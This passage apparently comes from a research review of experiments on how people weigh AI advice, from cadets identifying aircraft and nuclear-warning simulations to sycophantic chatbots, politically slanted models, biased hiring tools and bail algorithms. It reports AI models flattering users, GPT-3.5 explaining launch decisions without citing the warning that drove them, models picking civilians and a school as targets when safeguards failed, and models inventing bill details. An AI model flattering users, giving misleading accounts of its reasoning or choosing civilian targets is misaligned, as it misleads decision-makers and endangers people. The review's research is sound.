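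This could hide a real difference between the groups. In the practice rounds, civilians identified 52% of the aircraft correctly and cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, civilians would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the roughly 796 rounds in which they received correct advice. They switched in 78 of those, or 20%. Cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 rounds and switched in 29, or roughly half.

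On these assumptions, the cadets were much better at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, although the published aversion rates are almost identical. The true figures probably differ, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

### Does training explain the cadets' results?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest that the cadets may simply have been better at telling the aircraft apart. With two possible answers, a score of 52% is barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's, and are less likely to notice when the adviser is wrong. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time,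 compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Blind guessing over five rounds would produce a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the public's scores was 25. Luck could therefore explain most of the differences between civilians, and adjusting for practice scores leaves much of the effect of skill in place. The groups may also have differed in effort. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit, and the civilians' score of 52% with unlimited time suggests that some of them were not trying very hard.

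Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap well either. If it had protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but the regression showed no such pattern. The curve from the earlier survey may even predict that the cadets would switch more often than the civilians. Based on its coefficients, switching peaks at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. This comparison is rough because Kahn and colleagues calculated the scores slightly differently and the peak is lower in the earlier survey's raw data.

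The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and lived in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But the surveys measured how people respond to AI advice, and by 2025 many cadets would have seen a chatbot make things up.

Kahn and colleagues also cite, as evidence of good calibration, that the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the description called the adviser well tested and 4.6% when it said the adviser was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. In the experiment, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so this habit, though sensible in ordinary life, gained the cadets nothing.

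A convincing test of training would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course either before or after the experiment.

### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people with more direct military experience. They rebuilt the interface of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to select targets, then used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

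Participants preferred human intelligence officers over the AI system most strongly when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is the opposite of what the moral-buffer argument implies, because people who used the machine to escape responsibility should have found it most useful for the strikes that were hardest to justify. The team's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, mentions one possible reason for reluctance, that nobody may be clearly accountable when an AI system makes a mistake.

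This comparison, like Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's comparison of advisers, can't show whether the personnel approved too many strikes overall. Their reluctance was a mistake only if the AI system's targets were as reliable as the analysts'.

Shereshevsky writes that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. One reader's comment under Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, describes the explanations as three items of source data for each proposed strike.

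Closing the gap helps only if people get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The dermatology doctors in the previous section gave up right answers far more often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one, and three plausible items of intelligence might similarly persuade soldiers to accept a bad target. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. To find out whether explanations help soldiers, researchers would have to attach explanations to wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

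Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether the personnel were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, given press reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system approved some targets in 20 seconds. A survey can't show whether they were. It also can't predict how many strikes an army will carry out, because officers who approve a smaller share of AI-generated targets may still approve more in total if the system supplies enough of them.

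### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes an Australian simulation in which AI had no detectable effect. The participants, 81 trainee officers, had to guard a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the team carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera, and could shoot the stranger by clicking on them. Some clips had no labels, while others had right or wrong labels that imitated object-recognition software.

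Neither accurate nor inaccurate labels measurably changed how often the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the software little weight because they were confident in what they saw. They present this as a challenge to both optimists and pessimists, since both assume that soldiers will pay attention to the software.

The trainees may also have ignored the labels because even a correct label on a rifle did not show what its owner intended. Their orders were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons. A system that labelled the stranger as hostile, or recommended shooting, might have had more influence.

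With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Its result fits the pattern among the Dutch officials, who rarely followed a score when they could see the evidence against it. It provides little evidence about cases where the AI system is the only source of information, such as when it reports a pattern in thousands of intercepted messages that no officer could read in time.

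### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets are years away from advising a government, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. In October 2023 the officers read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a hypothetical large war against a peer adversary, and rated how much they trusted each version of it. Like the Italian study of policymakers, this was a conjoint experiment, in which nine features of the descriptions varied at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, and the casualties that resulted.

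Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The highest number of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, which is about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared human control. Whether adversaries such as China were using the same technology made no clear difference.

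These officers seem unlikely to defer to any machine, but they already knew the results of the technologies they were judging. A commander deciding whether to trust a system does not know how many civilians will die and has to rely on an estimate, from the system or from someone else. The survey also measured stated trust, which can differ from reliance. The cadets' average score for trust in AI was slightly higher than the civilians' (0.61 to 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did.

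Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the descriptions covered battlefield technology, with platforms, strikes and casualties. Officers may view an AI-guided weapon differently from an AI assessment of whether an enemy is bluffing. Lushenko argues that attitudes are probably similar at the battlefield and strategic levels and suggests that other researchers test this directly.

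Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted the technology more, by 0.14, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). Lushenko suggests that approval from political authorities may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If officers trust a system because Congress approved it, and Congress approved it because officers trusted it, each may believe that the other has checked it.

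### A false nuclear warning

The experiment closest to a leader's decision comes from an undergraduate thesis, Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

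One group worked without AI advice. The other two saw risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had manipulated them. In the first four crises, one of these groups saw only reasonable assessments, while the other saw one that was clearly far too high. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the system put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

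| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people, inferred from the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI system with a good record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI system that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The main result therefore depends on a difference of eight people. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the first two groups is about 5 to 41 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than observed.

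The system supposedly used the same 25 indicators as the participants, so it had no information they lacked. Participants could still have thought it interpreted the indicators better than they did. But four good assessments are weak grounds for starting a nuclear war, since a system that guessed by coin toss would get four in a row right one time in 16.

Tao's results also help to separate participants' beliefs about an attack from their threshold for launching. Across all the crises, participants typically became more likely than not to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. The system's estimate was 67%, so believing it would have been enough to make many people launch. Participants with the reliable system did raise their own estimates. The recommendation to strike might also have lowered their threshold, and comparing thresholds between the groups could show whether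 it did.

A single earlier failure brought the launch rate back to that of people without the system. But the fifth crisis tested only a false warning, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at judging the system's warnings or just less inclined to follow them. People who have seen a system fail might also ignore a true warning.

Tao acknowledges the other limits. No group received the same warning from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. About two thirds of the participants had no significant expertise. Real leaders may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, would be under far more stress, and might have trusted the system for years instead of four rounds.

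### What AI advisers recommend

The harm from deference depends on the advice. Tao gave the same crises to two of OpenAI's language models and ran each model ten times per condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI warning. With a warning from the reliable system, GPT-4 launched in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-3.5 in 9 of 10. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5's explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not mention the warning.

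An official who asked such a model for a second opinion would have received the same error as the first system made, supported by reasons that looked independent. Tao recommends running different warning systems in parallel, without letting one see another's output, and training them differently so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

Maxim Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025) examined what makes AI models recommend military intervention. Chupilkin wrote 640 short scenarios that varied factors such as public support, the chance of success and the expected deaths, and ran each 100 times. High domestic support and a high chance of victory most increased the models' tendency to recommend intervention. Civilian deaths, military deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each had around half as much effect. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave similar results.

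The scenarios have no right answer, and a legislator might weigh these factors in the same way. But legislators usually have a better sense of public opinion than a chatbot, and may already have taken it into account. If they treat the chatbot's recommendation as purely military when it also reflects public opinion, public opinion is counted twice. Asking a second chatbot may add little, because different companies' models are similar.

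*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. In the discussions the models simulated, team members agreed with one another too readily. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

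Those models are several generations old, and their rates of escalation are a poor guide to what current ones would do. More recent work suggests that the concern remains. In November, NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reported that in a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, AI had chosen civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets. Safeguards did not always prevent such choices. When they fail, the decision depends on whether the person reviewing the target notices what it is.

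### From snap decisions to a vote on war

An aircraft-identification task has little in common with a cabinet meeting because it has a right answer, takes seconds, and involves one person and one picture. Horowitz and Kahn partly justify surveying the public on the grounds that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. The results are most relevant to the people who supply a government with information.

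Errors at that rate can still reach ministers. Suppose an AI system misidentifies 50 of 1,000 aircraft, and analysts, like the cadets, switch to its wrong answer about 8% of the time. That adds about four errors, each of which appears in the briefing as an identification on which the system and an analyst agreed. Ministers will reasonably trust these identifications more because of that agreement, even though the analyst first disagreed with the system.

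Tao's experiment is closer to a leader's choice, but it tested people one at a time, while cabinets and legislatures decide in groups. Suppose nine ministers judged the false warning separately and decided by majority vote. If each had the 31.4% chance of launching found among people with the reliable system, a majority would vote to launch about 12% of the time. With the 8.8% chance found among people without AI, a majority would do so only about once in 2,000 votes. Majority voting therefore makes a mistaken launch less likely in both cases, but it is still far more likely with the AI warning than without it.

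None of these experiments tested a group whose members could argue about the AI's advice. Real ministers talk to one another and influence one another's judgments. A minister who had read the indicators might persuade the rest that the warning made no sense, but a prime minister who trusted the system could also win over doubtful colleagues.

A legislature debating whether to authorise force usually has hours or days, which should help members catch mistakes that people miss in ten seconds. But the extra time helps only if they have evidence to check. Participants in the aircraft task could look at the aircraft, and Tao's could read all 25 indicators. Most legislators would see a summary of classified intelligence and might not know that AI had helped to produce it. An experiment closer to their situation would give groups of legislators or their staff a day with a crisis briefing, make its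 AI assessment right for some groups and wrong for others, and let only some of them see the underlying evidence.

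## Experiments on whether AI advice corrects human bias

In experiments, AI advice has weakened some common errors of reasoning and strengthened at least one. Chatbots that mostly took the user's side still moved people away from their initial leanings, on average. But when researchers deliberately biased an AI system, people's policy views and hiring choices shifted towards that bias. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, not politicians.

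Suppose a minister has spent $2 billion on a railway that will cost another $3 billion to finish and bring benefits worth only $2 billion. A chatbot could correct the minister's reasoning by pointing out that the money already spent is gone either way. It could instead list reasons to finish the line because the question suggested that the minister wanted to. Or it could favour public transport no matter who asks. The same chatbot can do all three at different times, so an experiment on one of these behaviours is a poor guide to the others.

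### Errors of reasoning

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested whether a chatbot could protect people from four well-known errors. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, randomly divided into four groups. One group worked alone, and another could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "shown" group had to send the chatbot a message before answering each question. The "reflective" group had to do the same, but their chatbot prompted them to think instead of giving answers.

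For each error, BIT wrote two versions of a scenario and measured how much people's answers differed between them. The figures for the decoy effect come from BIT's regression table.

| Error | What differed between the versions | Difference without AI | Difference in the "shown" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: persisting because of money already spent | A worse meeting room had already cost $300, or only a $30 deposit | 29 points | 16 points |
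| Outcome bias: judging a choice by its result | A driver's usually more punctual route had made a passenger miss a flight, or had not | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: drifting towards an irrelevant number | People saw 100 or 50,000 before estimating daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy effect: choosing an option because it outshines a similar one | A list of magazine subscriptions included a bad deal, or did not | 10 points | 30 points |

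The chatbot probably reduced anchoring by supplying the answer. Without AI, the median estimate was about 600 births after the low anchor and 24,000 after the high anchor. BIT's regression implies medians of about 9,000 and 10,000 in the "shown" group, close to the true figure of about 9,900. A chatbot cannot give a legislator this kind of help with the cost of an untried programme, since nobody knows the answer yet, and its own guess could become the anchor.

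In the sunk-cost scenario, a library had offered a better room for free, so the hotel was the worse choice whether people had already paid it $300 or only a deposit. Among those who had paid $300, the share who stayed with the hotel fell from about 52% without AI to about 32% in the "shown" group. However, the scenario doesn't test sunk costs alone, because people who had paid only a deposit still owed the hotel $270, which gave them an extra reason to leave.

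The decoy result shows how AI can introduce an error. The magazine offered online access for $59, or a bundle of print and online access for $125. The decoy was a print-only subscription, also for $125. Without AI, adding the decoy did not make more people choose the bundle, although it had in earlier studies. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot sometimes identified the decoy, explained that it pushed people towards the bundle, and then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. When there was no decoy, the chatbot sometimes treated the bundle's price as a trick and favoured the cheaper option.

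People who could choose whether to consult the chatbot, as most legislators can, benefited less, with a clear reduction only in anchoring. The reflective chatbot did not clearly reduce any of the four errors, but it made people's moral judgments more consistent. Participants considered whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. The gap in approval between the two acts was about 71 points without AI and 56 points with the reflective chatbot. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the acts differ morally, as many philosophers think they do.

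BIT then took the chatbot away and gave everyone new scenarios about gym memberships and cinema tickets. It detected no difference between the people who had used AI and everyone else in how prone they were to the decoy and sunk-cost effects. There was no sign that correct advice had taught people to avoid the errors themselves, though they had used the chatbot for only a few minutes.

### Why drop-out weakens these results

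BIT's groups were comparable when randomly assigned but did not stay comparable, because more people dropped out of the two chatbot groups. Among attentive participants, 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 70% of the "shown" group and 65% of the "reflective" group. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, and the people who left differed from those who stayed in age, employment and income. If impatient people are also more prone to these errors, their departure would make the chatbot look helpful even if it had no effect.

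A rough calculation shows how much drop-out could explain. Suppose 100 people start in each group and the chatbot has no effect. The 70 people patient enough to finish with it would then show the same 16-point sunk-cost effect without it. The group without AI also keeps 24 less patient people, and to raise that group's average to 29 points, their effect would have to be about 67 points:

(70 × 16 + 24 × 67) / 94 ≈ 29

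That effect is very large but possible. For outcome bias, the same calculation gives about 96 points, which would mean that nearly all of the 24 chose a route purely by what had happened last time. Drop-out is therefore a more plausible explanation for the sunk-cost result than for the outcome-bias one.

This calculation assumes that the same kinds of people dropped out whichever version of a scenario they saw. BIT also checked the worst possible pattern of drop-out and found that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse.

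### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot that spots a textbook error may still agree with or flatter its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

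A broader experiment had a more encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults 10 decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or discussed the choice with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot usually learned their leaning from the opening message.

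The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

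One explanation is that people have already thought of most of the arguments for their own side. Suppose an aide who favours a bill knows five reasons to support it and one reason to oppose it. A chatbot lists those six reasons and two more objections. Five of the eight items support the bill, but the only ones new to the aide are the two objections.

A participant's first leaning may be right, so moving away from it is not always an improvement. But in the tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Longer thinking does not seem to explain the effect, because the effect depended on what the chatbot wrote.

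Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the AI instructed to make users feel confident in their leanings. The share of considerations supporting the user's leaning rose to 77%, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as without AI. Sycophancy therefore affected people's choices, but even strong sycophancy only cancelled the correction. The more sycophantic version also made participants more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, although it appeared to reduce their errors less. A politician's increased confidence after consulting a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of a better decision.

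### When advice confirms a belief

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how people respond to AI advice that confirms or contradicts what they believe. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI system then labelled the person "more likely" over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

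Participants who were nearly certain barely changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but made the largest changes of any participants when it disagreed. On average, participants stopped responding to an "over 21" label once their own estimate was above about 62%. Participants who received details of the system's accuracy followed the same pattern as those who did not.

Participants changed their estimates more when they started out confident and the AI contradicted them, which the usual rule for combining evidence would not predict. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups. After an "over 21" label, someone who had put the chance of "over 21" at 50% should move to 80%, a rise of 30 points, while someone who started at 10% should move to about 31%, a rise of only 21 points. The pattern in participants' responses helps people who are confidently wrong, but it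 also makes people who are confidently right easier to mislead.

The finding could also explain why sycophantic advice brought people's views closer together. If agreement barely moves people and disagreement moves them a lot, a conversation that is 62% agreement will still tend to pull them away from their first leaning. When the share of agreement rises to 77%, less disagreement pulls them away, so they stay closer to where they began but do not move much beyond it. Conlon and Schwardmann observed roughly this pattern. The explanation is tentative because they recorded which way people leaned but not how strongly, and because a one-line label about a face is much simpler than a conversation.

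The result for personal conflicts is harder to reconcile with the others. The choice of comparison may partly explain it. Conlon and Schwardmann note that an earlier version of that research compared sycophantic AI with AI designed to be the opposite, so it did not show whether people would have behaved better without AI. The subject may also matter, because in a personal quarrel the chatbot is given one side of the story by someone who wants to be in the right. A legislator who asks about a rival's criticism of their own bill is in a similar position, and AI advice may correct their bias less than it would for someone choosing an investment.

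### Slanted chatbots and policy views

An AI system can also favour one side of an issue regardless of the user's views. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which they had. Their opinions and budget allocations shifted towards the chatbot's side, whatever their own party. Allocating a budget is closer to a legislator's work than most tasks in these experiments.

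A larger experiment suggests that a chatbot's effect depends largely on whether it has been told to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; results from the 2026 revision) analysed 1,523 Americans' responses to proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in some cases after a three-minute conversation with an AI model. For each topic, the researchers chose models whose measured positions were unusually liberal or conservative. They instructed some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic.

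Models instructed to argue for a side shifted people's views by more than 10 percentage points compared with models without such instructions. When the models behaved naturally, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and Aldahoul and colleagues ruled out an effect as large as the minimum they had decided in advance would matter.

For most offices, a chatbot's instructions may therefore be a greater risk than its ordinary leanings. Those instructions could come from a company that sells software to legislatures or from the office itself. If staff tell a chatbot to reflect the member's known positions, for instance, it may help with speeches but will give poor advice on whether those positions are right.

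The experiment tested a three-minute chat about a proposal. It does not show what happens over months of use, when the same model might order the facts in a hundred briefings. Even a small effect could matter if many offices used that model, because their errors would be biased in the same direction.

### How slanted current models are

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured the political positions of 43 models, including 2026 releases such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models questions from a large survey of American voters, and every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side. Across models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. When they asked the models to vote on 1,221 measures that had come before Congress, most models fell between the two parties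 on the main partisan scale.

Forced choices like these can exaggerate the slant users encounter. So the researchers gave five newer models 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and had three other AI models classify the answers.

| Model | Liberal answers | Neutral answers | Conservative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 64.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 76.2% | 2.9% |
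| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 66.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 79.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 79.4% | 4.1% |

Most answers were neutral, which may be why the models persuaded nobody when they behaved naturally. The classifications are rough, since all three judges agreed on only 52% to 64% of the answers. An answer labelled "liberal" is not necessarily wrong, because an accurate answer can favour one party's position.

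A model's political slant can vary widely by topic, which an average does not show. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice, so members of defence and justice committees could get opposite slants from the same model.

The slant seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In three families of models, the raw versions were mostly near the political centre, and the chatbot versions were close to strong Democrats. Developers can therefore change a model's slant by changing this training, and an office might not notice when an update shifts the slant.

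### Invented reasons for real bills

Outside the United States, a lack of local knowledge may be a bigger problem than ideology. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the text of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the likely justification for each. They then used an AI judge to compare these justifications with the official explanatory memoranda.

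Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, while three from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.00. All six did well on standard legislation, such as bills that bring national law into line with an EU directive. On bills with unusual political origins, they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the official memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with wrong details, such as invented article numbers.

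Lucau and Voicu conclude that legislators face more risk from such ignorance than from a stable ideological slant. The evidence for the ignorance is stronger than the evidence for this comparison, because 15 bills are too few to rule out a modest slant. Matching the official memorandum is also an odd standard for advice, because a memorandum presents the case for a bill, and a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know what it leaves out. No legislators took part, so the study cannot show whether they would have spotted the invented reasons.

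### Biased recommendations about job candidates

Slanted AI advice can affect choices between people as well as policies. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to act as recruiters. In each round, participants read five CVs and chose three people to interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Some rounds included recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group.

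*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that people filling high-status jobs without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. This rose to 90.4% when the AI recommended only white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. Participants therefore followed the AI about equally often whether or not its recommendations fitted a common stereotype, which is evidence against selective adherence for these jobs.

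Participants also copied the AI's milder biases. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, participants did so about 75% of the time.

Each of these choices was defensible on its own. Following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie when there are four similar candidates and four minutes to decide, and a shortlist of two white candidates and one non-white candidate looks unremarkable. The bias becomes obvious only when 90 out of 100 shortlists lean the same way. Each participant completed only four rounds, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A committee that asks AI to suggest witnesses could have the same difficulty, because each list might look reasonable even if the lists repeatedly left out one point of view.

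Doubting the AI did not reliably stop it from influencing people. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference either.

Some evidence from professionals is more favourable to human judgment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone, and that lists were also fairer when recruiters deliberated more. But recruiters who search a database themselves have no recommendation to copy, so this result does not show that professionals would resist biased advice.

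### What a warning about bias does

Politicians often accuse chatbots of favouring the other side, which can reduce the chatbots' influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

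On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which therefore reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. After the warning, participants wrote more and argued harder rather than simply ignoring ChatGPT.

In this experiment, ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists hold, so the warning made people resist advice that was probably right. A politician could use such a warning to discredit an inconvenient but accurate analysis. The strongest warning also reduced support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy, which might lead some of them to hide their use of it.

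### Whether politicians would be harder to sway

None of these experiments measured how AI advice changes legislators' views. Political scientists have usually found that persuasion works mainly on people who know or care little about politics, which would make legislators hard to influence. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, however, people with a strong interest in politics seemed as easy to sway as everyone else. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise found no sign that the effect of their warnings depended on how much people said they knew about the topic.

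Results from voters are only weak evidence about legislators. Even a voter who follows the news closely knows much less about a bill than the member who wrote it, and does not have to explain a change of mind to a party leader or a local newspaper. Participants in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues changed their views less when a model argued against their party. Legislators are usually stronger partisans than voters, so they may resist such arguments even more.

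Party loyalty offers less protection on technical questions where the party has no position, such as how to set capital rules for small banks. On these questions, a legislator who knows little about the subject may be almost as open to influence as the members of the public in these experiments.

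## Field studies of judges and child-protection workers

Field studies follow professionals who use an algorithm on real cases. In a randomised trial in Colorado, a risk score helped child-protection teams prevent harm, although the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. In a large American city, most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they sometimes overrode.

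Field data capture pressures that a short experiment cannot. A mistake can injure a child or put someone in jail. A judge may see the same tool in hundreds of cases, enough to learn its faults or to stop looking at it. Time is also short, with bail hearings generally lasting less than five minutes in the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Judges may also have to face voters, and Angelova and colleagues found that judges more often followed recommendations to detain just before a competitive election.

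Researchers have less control in the field than in an experiment, and the tools studied are much simpler than current AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that most risk tools now in use rest on older statistical methods. Many add up points for facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests. The bail judges had the full list of factors and could work out the score themselves, which nobody can do with a chatbot's answer.

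### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. To evaluate that decision, researchers need to know whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence if released. They can observe this only for defendants the judge released, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the "selective label" problem.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. An algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same ones.

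| Group | Defendants | Missed court or reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 8 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 10 | 4 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Judge and algorithm both detain | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 (15%) got into trouble. The algorithm's rate depends on the 10 people it would have released but the judge kept in jail. Its rate is 10% (8 in 80) if none of them would have got into trouble, and 22.5% (18 in 80) if all of them would have. The algorithm did better than the judge if fewer than 4 of the 10 would have got into trouble, but court records cannot show how many would have.

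The judge may have jailed these 10 for something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. If so, they would be more dangerous than released defendants with the same score, and researchers who assumed that the two groups would have behaved alike would underestimate their risk.

A better method uses courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the behaviour of people whom only lenient judges release to estimate what strict judges' detainees would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. Without this step, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Researchers cannot study legislatures this way, because bills are not randomly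 assigned to them.

Judges may also have goals other than preventing crime. A sentencing judge considers what punishment a defendant deserves, so a light sentence for a high-risk person does not necessarily mean the judge misjudged the risk. Bail is easier to study because the law in some places, including this city, requires judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new offences.

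### A risk score in child protection

A randomised trial compares average outcomes in two similar groups, so researchers don't have to guess what would have happened in individual cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a 17-month trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator. Teams investigate about 30% of reports.

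The algorithm predicted, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities were to place a child in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The workers already had access to nearly all the information it used.

After the team heard the allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen listed a score for each child and showed the household's highest one most prominently. A chart gave the probability of foster care as under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. The teams seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score. They got no explanation of why a score was high or low.

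The trial covered 4,681 children. The screen showed no score for a randomly chosen group of households, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

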